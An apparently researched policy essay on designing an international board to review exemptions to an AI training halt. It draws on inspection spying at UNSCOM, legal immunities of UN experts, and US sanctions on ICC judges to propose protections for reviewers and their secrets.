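Suppose the side-effects run has 1,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 30 of them. The inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that cheated in 100 stretches, but only a 26% chance if it cheated in 10. The repeats would use 3% of the run's computation, or about a day on 1,150 H100 chips. Matching results would be evidence only that the developer had trained the model as it said, not that the model is safe.

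Scher and colleagues also want AI chips to have built-in, tamper-resistant mechanisms that could distinguish training from ordinary use and reduce the need for inspections. Until these exist, they expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips.

### Reviewing the side-effects model

For the side-effects application, most of the board doesn't need to read the code. All the members, along with the pharmacologist and other specialists from the roster, could receive the model's size, the FLOP estimate, the sources and amount of data, the planned tests and the results for existing models. That is enough for the pharmacologist to notice the suspiciously large amount of data.

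Perhaps four people would read the code: the two training engineers, a capability evaluator and the security specialist. They would use the board's computer in a guarded room at the developer's site and leave their notes there, so that the board does not build up a library of every applicant's secrets, which would attract thieves. METR (2026) reported two near-misses of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake.

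The review could then proceed as follows:

1. The developer submits fingerprints of its code and data, so that it cannot quietly change either.
2. The engineers read the code and repeat one of the developer's smaller training runs with settings they choose.
3. The misuse specialist sends queries to the data and reads 200 passages chosen at random by the board. If even 5% of the passages were ordinary text, such a sample would almost certainly contain some.
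4. The code readers report to the whole board on everything that affects the risk, without explaining how to reproduce the methods.
5. If the board approves the run, inspectors check the fingerprints at the start and repeat random stretches of training as it goes on.

If the engineers find the method that halves the computation needed, they could tell the other members that the model may turn out as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP by ordinary methods. The members would then know enough to vote, and only four people would know the method.

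The developer could still refuse to show the new part of its code. The board should then treat every claim that depends on that code as unproven, which would probably mean refusing the exemption. The developer could also withdraw its application to keep the code secret.

The developer could propose redactions to the published report, with reasons, and the board would decide whether to accept them. The governments voting on the exemption would receive the confidential findings, including any dissent and a list of everything the developer had withheld. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors might insist on reading the code as well. The board could let each government choose one of the two engineers from the board's list of training specialists, so that each trusted the judgement of someone in the room. However, an engineer could memorise the method and pass it to that government,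 and guards and logbooks could not prevent this.

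## How have states used inspection bodies for spying?

Governments have used international inspectors to collect intelligence. The best-documented case is the UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM), which searched the country for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. After the spying became public, the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body it hoped would be harder to misuse, so the case gives some evidence about which safeguards work.

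### Staff on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. Many Council members expected the job to take about a year, so UNSCOM started without an approved budget or long-term posts, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a study by its successor, UNMOVIC.

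Governments supplied UNSCOM's experts and paid their salaries. The UN paid only for support staff, such as secretaries and travel clerks, and for inspectors' living costs in Iraq. Ewen Buchanan, who joined in 1995, told Krasno in a *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that he had already left the British Foreign Office when a colleague there offered him the job, with Britain paying. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8% of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales, and this share eventually came to much more than UNSCOM spent. Nearly all its experts were still on loan even then, so lack of money was not the only reason for borrowing them.

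UNSCOM also relied on governments for intelligence. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and about 40 countries helped. Many sent intelligence and weapons experts, including a senior KGB officer from Russia, to serve on the inspection teams, according to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999).

### From scanners to hidden devices

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan. He revealed that the units hiding weapons from the inspectors also guarded Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped on those units to find weapons would therefore also learn how Iraq protected its president.

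Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israel for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, approved their use in 1996. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and that the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

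In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and planted automatic devices, which sent the signals by satellite to the US National Security Agency. US officials said carrying scanners had become too dangerous for inspectors. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain full control of the results.

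After the takeover, UNSCOM could no longer tell what it was missing. Israel had given it complete transcripts, but the American agency returned only parts of them. Washington allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the material: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the US government let them visit the agency's headquarters to inspect the raw material.

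### What Washington admitted

Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of undermining UNSCOM by cutting off intelligence. On 6 January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, citing sources in UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security forces. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected the Post's account of what Annan believed. Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone, but within two days US officials had confirmed much of the story.

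| Claim | Who made it | US government's response |
|---|---|---|
| The United States intercepted Iraqi security forces' radio messages through UNSCOM | Press reports, January 1999 | Confirmed, but said UNSCOM had asked for help |
| It kept some of the material for itself | Press reports, January 1999 | Confirmed, but said the material was of little value |
| American spies worked undercover on inspection teams | The New York Times, January 1999 | Unnamed officials confirmed it |
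| The intercepts helped choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes | Press reports, January 1999 | Officials conceded that they gave details of possible targets, but called the help modest |
| Technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment to listen to the Iraqi army | The Washington Post, March 1999, citing unnamed US officials | Refused to comment directly |
| CIA officers on an inspection team may have organised a coup attempt in June 1996 | Ritter, in a 1999 book | Denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to overthrow the regime |

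The allegation about the antennas is the most serious for anyone designing an inspection body. UNSCOM's leaders had approved the radio interception, but all denied knowing about the antennas. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the antenna operation also reportedly collected information unrelated to banned weapons. American technicians had installed the video system for UNSCOM. If the report is true, they could hide the antennas because UNSCOM had let a government supply both the equipment and the people who maintained it.

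Ritter's claims about the coup are weaker. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that he did not provide proof of everything in his book.

In a July 1999 interview, after leaving UNSCOM, Butler said he had approved some technical help from intelligence agencies, refused other offers, and relied on such help less than Ekeus had (Scoblic 1999, *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*). He said he did not know whether anyone had added a secret circuit, but he knew that members of his staff had leaked reports and assessments to the governments that had sent them to UNSCOM. He added that he was not talking about Americans. Those staff needed no hidden equipment because they already had the information and their governments were paying them.

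### How much the intelligence helped

Iraq had promised to declare its weapons but hid many of them, so inspectors who relied only on its declarations would have missed them. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) noted that the inspectors' successes had always depended on intelligence such as defectors' tips and satellite photographs. Butler recalled that a U-2 had photographed about 100 trucks in the desert after inspectors approached a suspected weapons store. Iraq then told UNSCOM there had been no trucks.

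Outside information also helped UNSCOM uncover Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX. Inspectors combined purchase records, information from suppliers, defectors' accounts, documents, interviews with Iraqi scientists, and chemical samples. By 1999 they had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen or confirmed the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999).

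The radio interception is harder to defend than the tips and photographs. Inspectors learned from it how Iraq concealed weapons, but they never got the messages in time to act on them, because analysts abroad had to decode and translate them first. Britain's analysts reportedly found 99% of the conversations useless.

The scandal also made it harder to send inspectors back, because the reports gave Iraq's supporters on the Security Council a strong argument for abolishing UNSCOM. It was only one obstacle, since Iraq had stopped cooperating in August 1998 and the inspectors had left just before American and British air strikes that December. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for nearly four years, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq resumed banned missile work during that time.

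### One-way intelligence

In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, how to restart inspections in Iraq. The panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and limit its use of staff whom governments lent for free. States would keep supplying intelligence, but the relationship would be "one-way only". Inspectors could ask a government to clarify a tip but could not give it information from Iraq in return.

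In December 1999 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). It replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. *UN Resolution 1284* made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, who may not take instructions from governments. According to the Arms Control Association, this was partly to keep national intelligence agents off the inspection teams.

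UNMOVIC made several changes:

- It hired its headquarters staff on fixed-term contracts. Inspectors from more than 50 countries waited on a roster and became UN employees when it called them up.
- Only Blix and a single office could receive intelligence from governments.
- It bought commercial satellite images, so that it could check some sites without asking a government for photographs.

Blix told an audience in 2004 that intelligence services should give inspectors tips on where to look without getting anything in return, according to *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004). But governments like to hear whether their information was right, and UNMOVIC suspected that some sent less because it would not tell them.

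UNMOVIC also struggled to find experts from outside the countries that had lent them to UNSCOM, because few people had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk and they came from very few countries. About a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff stayed on. Their new contracts changed who paid them, but they still knew people in the places where they had learned their trade.

### Phones, photographs and Wi-Fi

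UNMOVIC inspected 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, when it left Iraq just before the American-led invasion. Accusations of spying soon followed, this time mostly about eavesdropping on the UN itself. In February 2004 Clare Short, a former British minister, said British intelligence had bugged Annan's office. MacAskill's *Blix I Was a Target Too* reports that an Australian broadcaster cited an intelligence official as saying that spies had routinely monitored Blix's mobile phone calls from Iraq. These remain allegations, but there is firmer evidence that America spied on diplomats. Katharine Gun, a British government translator, leaked a 2003 memo in which the National Security Agency asked for British help in monitoring Security Council delegations.

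Blix also said that an American official had shown him photographs that he believed must have come from inside UNMOVIC. He did not know whether a staff member had handed them over or somebody had broken into a secure fax. Employing staff directly would not have prevented a break-in to the fax.

UNMOVIC accepted some of this risk. A member state had helped provide its encryption, and UNMOVIC recognised that the most capable intelligence services could probably read its messages. Its priority was to keep its inspection plans secret from Iraq.

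The chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, was the target of a similar attack in April 2018, when Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park beside its headquarters in The Hague. Their car contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi. The OPCW had been working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain, and was about to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men and, in October, announced the operation. Russia called their visit routine.

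Dutch officials said the Russians also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW. An exemption board that sent a partly trained model to an outside laboratory for testing would have to protect that laboratory as well.

### Iran's accusations

A country can also accuse inspectors of spying to justify keeping them out. In June 2025, Iranian state media reported that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Shortly afterward, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several Iranian scientists. An Iranian member of parliament later said that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. Outsiders have been unable to confirm either claim.

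Iranian officials also said that a critical IAEA report had given Israel a pretext. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that the report could not justify an attack and that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. He said the agency was impartial, but it would have struggled to prove that none of its staff had ever passed on a name.

In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left. Some returned in August, but at the start of 2026 they still had no access to the bombed enrichment sites, so the agency could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That level is close to weapons grade. Iranian officials continued to accuse the agency of bias in 2026, partly because it had not condemned the attacks.

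IAEA rules let states refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced ones. Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's core group in Iran. The agency lost many of its uranium enrichment experts at once.

### What a training method is worth

If somebody discovers a hidden weapons store, its owner can make that knowledge useless by moving the weapons, but a developer has no similar remedy once somebody has copied its training method. If the method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a country with $10 billion of AI chips gains roughly as much from stealing it as from buying another $10 billion of chips.

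At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a stolen method that halves the computation needed is worth about seven or eight months of progress. A halt would slow that progress, so the advantage would last longer.

The states that spied through UNSCOM put few of their own secrets at risk, because Iraq was the only country under inspection. Under an AI halt, many of the reviewers and many of the applicants would come from the United States and China. Both countries would have secrets to lose if spying became normal, which might restrain them. But whichever country was behind would have more to gain, and it might accept the loss of its own weaker methods to get the other's.

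### Which safeguards would work for AI?

UNMOVIC's limit on borrowed staff is the easiest of its rules to copy. A board that pays its own reviewers removes the most obvious reason for them to report to someone else. It could still use academics for a few weeks at a time by putting them on its payroll, as UNMOVIC did with inspectors on its roster. Staff from national laboratories are riskier because they usually expect to return to a government employer. They could judge drug safety or the economic case for a model, but the board should not let them read training code.

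It is just as important for the board to own its reviewers' computers, choose the technicians who maintain them, and keep any machine that holds training code off every network. UNMOVIC mainly wanted to hide its plans from Iraq, so it could tolerate encryption that the most capable countries might break. An exemption board would have to protect its secrets from those more capable countries.

Teams of mixed nationality would help less with AI than they did in Iraq. There they made it harder to claim that every team served the same government, and they would also make an AI board's verdict more credible. But each additional nationality among the people who read the code gives another government a possible source. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of passing on the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 19% with four readers and 64% with 20. The board should therefore include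 members from many countries but let only a few of them read the code.

Letting only a few people read the code is a form of compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information they need. It would protect a training method fairly well, but it can also hide dangers. Inspectors found the VX programme by combining many kinds of evidence, and a board that split one developer's code among several reviewers might miss how the parts work together. At least two people should see all of the code. The board should also decide for itself who sees what, because the arrangement in 1998 let the United States decide how much UNSCOM knew.

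One-way intelligence, in which governments pass information to the board and get no intelligence in return, would suit an exemption board. If American intelligence learned that the developer of the drug side-effects model had an unreleased model that could already do the job, it could tell the board, which could then ask the developer. The board should tell the Americans only what it tells every government, because even confirming a tip could reveal something about a rival's plans. A government could also invent a tip to make the board examine one part of a competitor's code, and hope to learn from the published findings. The board should therefore look for independent evidence before acting on a tip, and publish its findings in the same form whether or not it received one.

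Unlike UNSCOM, the board would also have a way to catch thieves. Somebody who steals a training method has to use it in a training run to benefit, and under both MIRI drafts reviewers would see the code for any lawful run above 10^22 FLOP. If a competitor's next plan contained the same unusual method, the engineers who had read the original plan could recognise it. The match would justify an investigation but would not prove theft, since two companies can have the same idea. Reviewers would also miss a thief who trained in secret.

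Applicants will want to refuse individual reviewers, sometimes with good reason. A developer might know that a reviewer used to work for a foreign intelligence service. But if the board has only five or six training specialists, a country that rejects two of them has removed at least a third of them. An applicant needs the board's approval, so it has less reason than Iran to block the whole review and is more likely to reject the toughest reviewers.

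The Chemical Weapons Convention strikes a reasonable compromise by letting a country reject inspectors when the OPCW proposes them, but not remove them from a team once it has been told of an inspection. An exemption board could publish its list of code readers each year and let each country reject one without giving a reason. Any further objection would need evidence, which a separate panel would assess. Nobody could object to a code reader after an application arrived.

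The board should also expect false accusations and keep records that help it answer them. If the computers log every file a reviewer opens, the board can show that a reviewer accused of stealing a method never saw the code, although it cannot prove that a reviewer who did read the code kept it secret.

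## What protects reviewers from their own governments?

A government that wants a rival's training method, or a particular vote, can pressure a reviewer who is its citizen by refusing permission to travel, cancelling a security clearance or warning employers against hiring them. Guards and logbooks cannot protect the reviewer from this. International organisations have had rules against such pressure since 1945, and courts have tested those rules many times.

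### The promise and the immunity

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars the Secretary-General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits each member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of their work and not to try to influence them. New staff take an oath to follow these rules, but the article sets no penalty for a state that breaks its commitment.

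The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute contains nearly the same clause and adds a duty to keep industrial secrets. The OPCW's version specifically mentions inspectors. These clauses cover employees, but rules the UN adopted in 2002 require its outside experts to make a similar promise.

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations adds functional immunity, which protects people from legal process for what they say or do in an official role. It has separate rules for staff and for "experts on mission", who work for the UN without being employees. Part-time members of a UN exemption board would probably count as experts on mission.

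| Protection | Staff | Experts on mission |
|---|---|---|
| From lawsuits and prosecution over official words and acts | Yes | Yes, even after the mission |
| From arrest | Only the most senior | Yes, during the mission |
| From immigration restrictions on spouses and dependants | Yes | No |
| From tax on UN pay, and from military service | Yes | No |

The Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive the immunity of an official or expert if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN, according to the convention's text at the National Library of New Zealand. A reviewer's government therefore has no say unless it can persuade the Secretary-General, whose own immunity only the Security Council can waive. State delegates have much less protection, because their governments can waive their immunity and the convention gives them none against the state they represent.

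States can also weaken the convention through reservations, which are declarations that they do not accept certain clauses. When the United States joined in 1970, it refused to exempt its own citizens and permanent residents from tax and military service. China joined in 1979 but rejected the clause that lets the International Court of Justice settle disputes with the UN. Neither reservation removes the immunity for official words and acts, but China could decline to treat the court's opinion as binding in a dispute over a Chinese reviewer's immunity.

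An agency outside the UN would need its own agreement on immunities. The agency's founders could forbid reservations to it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles, and state that reviewers' immunity applies in their own countries too.

### Loyalty investigations at the UN

In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury began questioning Americans at the UN about communism. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed many of them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on American UN employees and job applicants. Lie let the FBI take fingerprints inside UN headquarters.

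Twenty-one of the dismissed staff appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes because the UN is immune from national courts. Eleven won in August 1953. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of them, but Dag Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor, refused, so the tribunal awarded those four money instead.

The awards to the 11 totaled about $179,000. The United States opposed paying them, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. The court advised in 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not. The UN paid, but the four who had won reinstatement never got their jobs back. The loyalty checks lasted until the mid-1980s, when American courts found that they violated freedom of speech.

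The American government could not dismiss UN staff, but it could press Secretary-General Trygve Lie to do so. An exemption board could face the same problem, so its director alone should not be able to dismiss a reviewer or waive their immunity. A panel of judges from several countries could make both decisions.

### A Romanian expert and a Malaysian one

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer, was writing a report for the UN on human rights and young people when he failed to appear in Geneva in 1987. Romania said he was ill. In letters to the UN, Mazilu said that the government had refused to let him travel and forced him to retire from the foreign ministry, and that police were watching him and his family.

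In December 1989 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that experts on UN missions have immunity for the whole mission, whether or not they travel, and that they can rely on it against their own state unless that state has made a valid reservation. The court rejected Romania's argument that an expert had no immunity in his own country unless he was travelling for the UN.

The court did not rule on whether Romania had broken the law, because the UN had asked only whether the convention applied. Mazilu had managed to send the UN his report, which it circulated that summer without him. A week after the court's opinion, a revolution overthrew the Romanian government and freed Mazilu.

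The law gave more protection to Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's expert on the independence of judges. In 1995 a British magazine quoted him on whether certain companies had too much influence over Malaysian courts. Two companies sued him for defamation, claiming 30 million ringgit (then about $12 million), and other suits followed. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken as a UN expert, but the Malaysian courts let the first case continue.

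In April 1999 the International Court of Justice decided by 14 votes to 1 that Cumaraswamy was immune. It said national courts must give great weight to the Secretary-General's finding and must settle a claim of immunity first. It also held unanimously that he should not have to pay any costs the Malaysian courts imposed. Malaysia had accepted the clause that makes such opinions decisive. Its High Court dismissed the first suit in 2000, more than three years after the companies filed it.

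If a developer sued a member of an exemption board for calling its safety tests worthless, functional immunity should eventually stop the case, though the board would need to pay for lawyers in the meantime. Immunity from lawsuits would not help a member whose own government stopped them from travelling, because a government can do that without suing.

### Reviewers on loan

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN, resigned from Soviet service in February 1983 and applied for asylum in the United States. His UN supervisors praised his work and wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire that December. Its tribunal rejected his appeal, reasoning that a secondment needs the agreement of the employee, the UN and the government, so he could not expect a renewal without Soviet consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice left that judgment in place.

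In *Qiu* (1990), the UN's tribunal ruled in favour of three Chinese staff members whom the UN had declined to keep because their government wanted them back. The tribunal found that they had not been on genuine secondment.

Governments could keep some control over the careers of people they had lent to the UN, despite Article 100. Much of UNSCOM's staff depended on their governments even more, because those governments paid them directly. An exemption board's contracts with its reviewers should therefore state that no government's consent is needed to renew or extend them, although a contract cannot make a national laboratory take a reviewer back.

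### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW. Its member states re-elected him unanimously in 2000, but in 2002 the United States asked for his removal, as the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas notes. American officials complained about his management, but Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the US government was considering war. In April 2002 the member states voted to dismiss him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

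Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which also hears cases from other international bodies. He filed his complaint in July 2002 (*Judgment No. 2232*), and the tribunal ruled in his favour on 16 July 2003 (Stanič 2004). It held that member states could not end an official's fixed term simply because they had lost confidence in the official, since that would leave every international official open to political pressure.

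The judgment set aside a decision by the OPCW's highest body, and the legal commentary *Casenote* describes this as a possible new direction in the law. The OPCW paid Bustani what he would have earned until his term ended in May 2005, less any other earnings, plus €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had already replaced him, so the United States still got the change it wanted.

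Bustani later told The Intercept that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, had warned him, "We know where your kids live." Bolton has said he offered Bustani a dignified exit if he left voluntarily. If a government did threaten an official's children, an employment tribunal could not protect them.

### Sanctions on judges and a UN expert

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who help the court investigate Americans or the citizens of certain allies. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. It had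 also sanctioned both deputy prosecutors and the former chief prosecutor.

The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Washington has used the same kind of restrictions against Vladimir Putin and Osama bin Laden. The restrictions bar the officials and their families from entering the United States. Sanctioned officials have also lost bank accounts and access to some technology platforms, according to JURIST's *ICC judges sue Trump for unconstitutional sanctions* (2026). Banks outside the United States often cut them off because they fear losing access to the American financial system. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that the American travel company Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

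Immunity from legal process does not protect a judge from sanctions, because a government can impose them without taking the judge to court. It adds the judge's name to a list, and private companies then stop doing business with the judge.

Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, has been under the same sanctions since July 2025. She had recommended that the ICC prosecute Israelis and Americans. A judge pointed out that her recommendation did not bind anyone, in the opinion attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). UN rules do not let her sue in her own name, so her husband and daughter, both American citizens according to Just Security, sued instead.

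In May 2026 the judge ordered the government to take her off the list, finding that she had "done nothing more than speak". An appeals court suspended the order nine days later, and she was back on the list by the end of the month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court*. Two appeal judges suggested that the US Constitution may not protect a foreigner's speech abroad. The appeal was still pending in August.

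American citizens who wanted to work with the ICC have done much better. In July 2025 Judge Jesse Furman permanently barred the government from enforcing the order against two law professors, and another judge temporarily protected two human rights advocates. When Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the ICC, sued over the order, the government gave him a licence to continue his work instead of defending the order. In October 2026 Furman also protected two US-based human rights groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

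Three judges, from Canada, Uganda and Benin, sued in June 2026. They argue that the sanctions exceed the president's powers, and two of them also argue that the government took their property without a hearing. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al*, a page by lawyers for one of the judges, says all three have continued their work. In July the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judges were still suing when the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself on 9 October, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

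*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the new sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027 and will punish companies and individuals who provide services to the court. A committee of the member states demanded their immediate withdrawal in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*. But several diplomats told van den Berg privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states, which is one of Washington's main complaints. At least five countries have reportedly responded to an American campaign urging countries to abandon the court. Pressure on an institution can therefore get results even if its judges do not give way.

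Similar sanctions could quickly disable an exemption board. Under the ICC order, Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person face up to 20 years in prison. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese engineer on the board on the same terms, American colleagues might need a government licence to brief that engineer, and American companies could not supply the engineer with AI assistants or cloud computing. If Washington sanctioned the whole board, an American developer might break the law by answering its questions.

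The United States never joined the ICC, but it would presumably have to join a halt for the halt to work. The treaty could then define sanctions on a reviewer as a breach. This would give other members grounds for a legal complaint, but a complaint would not make a bank reopen a sanctioned reviewer's account.

### What the law can protect

Courts have been fairly good at stopping lawsuits over official statements and at making organisations compensate people they dismissed unlawfully. Both remedies are slow, and neither covers most of what a government can do to a reviewer at home. It can delay a passport, cancel a clearance or question the reviewer's relatives without citing the board's work. A tribunal can order the board to pay the rest of a reviewer's contract but can't make a university or company hire the reviewer afterwards.

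Meng Hongwei's case shows that an international post may give its holder little protection from his own government. Meng was president of Interpol, the international police organisation based in France, and a vice-minister in China. He disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018, and Interpol soon received and accepted his resignation. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery. China said he had confessed, but his wife said the case was political. France granted her and their children asylum.

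### Terms, pensions and somewhere to live

A reviewer who wants reappointment has a reason to please whoever controls it. In a 2008 study of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, the political scientist Erik Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. The court's judges then served renewable six-year terms, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term.

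A long single term would also suit an exemption board, but nine years may be too long for people who need current knowledge of AI training, so six might be better. A single term would make finding another job afterward more pressing for reviewers, especially those in mid-career.

The board could reduce that worry by paying reviewers after they leave. If it paid each group of 12 training specialists $1 million a year per person for six years and then half that for five years, the later payments would total $30 million, or $5 million for each year the group served. That would add about a quarter to the $20 million a year that the board's reviewers would cost. The later payments could also cover the cooling-off period.

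A reviewer's pension should come from a fund that their government cannot seize or block, but the reviewer also needs a bank that will accept the payments. The ICC reportedly paid its staff three months' salary in advance in early 2025, before the sanctions began. An exemption board could go further and get its host country to guarantee every member a basic bank account in the local currency.

The host country could also promise permanent residence to reviewers and their immediate families. American law already lets some long-serving retired officials of international organisations stay in the country. The promise should take effect on the day a reviewer starts work, because a reviewer who applies for asylum after a controversial vote may wait years for an answer. Families should move at the same time, before their government has a reason to keep them. Even so, most reviewers will leave parents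 or siblings behind.

### Should the board hide its votes?

The United States sanctioned two ICC judges in December 2025, three days after they voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited their votes in his announcement. If the court had not revealed how each judge voted, he would have had to guess which judges were in the majority or sanction the whole panel.

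The law scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court cannot fully have independence, accountability to states and openness about individual votes at once. If states can both see a judge's votes and refuse to reappoint the judge, they can punish unwelcome decisions. A court can protect its judges by removing either power.

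| Court | Can states reappoint judges? | Are individual votes public? | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights | No | Yes | Accountability through reappointment |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes, after six years | No | Openness |

Limiting reviewers to a single term would put an exemption board in the same position as the European Court of Human Rights. But the trilemma mainly concerns reappointment, and a government can punish a reviewer in many other ways, so the board may also need secret votes.

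Secret voting also makes bribes and threats less effective, because a government cannot check how a reviewer voted. This holds only if the ballot leaves no proof of the reviewer's vote and colleagues do not disclose it.

On a small board, though, secrecy can easily fail. A published result of nine votes to nil reveals how every member voted, so the board should announce only whether it approved a run. If the board has only one specialist in chemical weapons, everybody will know who wrote the paragraphs on nerve agents, even in an unsigned opinion. The members could adopt each paragraph as a group and publish dissenting arguments without names, though an expert's style and favourite evidence may still identify the author.

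Secret ballots would make reviewers considerably less accountable. Outsiders could not see whether a member always voted for the same company or blocked every application. Pham-Kanter could compare votes with financial ties only because the FDA's committees vote in public, and no one could do such a study of the exemption board if its ballots were secret. Secrecy would also protect a reviewer who was following a government's orders.

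A sealed record of votes would restore some of the accountability lost through secret voting. An independent inspector could see how each reviewer voted, compare the votes with reviewers' declared interests and report suspicious patterns to the panel that can dismiss a reviewer. Researchers could receive the names after perhaps 20 years. Governments would have to trust the inspector, and the record would be an obvious target for hackers, so the inspector should keep it on paper.

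Secret voting should apply only to the experts' assessment. When states vote on whether to accept the risk, their delegates should vote openly, since they are supposed to answer to their governments and the public needs to know what those governments decided.

### An American with a clearance, a Chinese engineer with a passport

Suppose the board includes an American security specialist who has worked at a weapons laboratory and a Chinese engineer who has trained large models. Both conclude that an exemption for the drug side-effects model would be too dangerous, but their governments want the board to approve it.

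The US government could not easily prosecute the American specialist for an opinion, and American judges have been willing to protect citizens who work with an international court. The law gives much less protection to the specialist's clearance, which they would need to return to the laboratory. The US Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to question the government's reasons for refusing or revoking one.

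Governments may also punish a reviewer's employer. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned within days. A company that depends on government contracts might therefore hesitate to hire a former reviewer.

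An active security clearance can also conflict with the duty not to take instructions. Clearance holders must report some close or continuing contacts with foreigners, and on an international board these could include their colleagues. Senator Warner's AI Risk Board would require clearances, but an exemption board should ask its members to give theirs up before they start. Members may still hope to regain their clearances, so the board should prefer Americans who can earn a living without one, such as university researchers and people near retirement.

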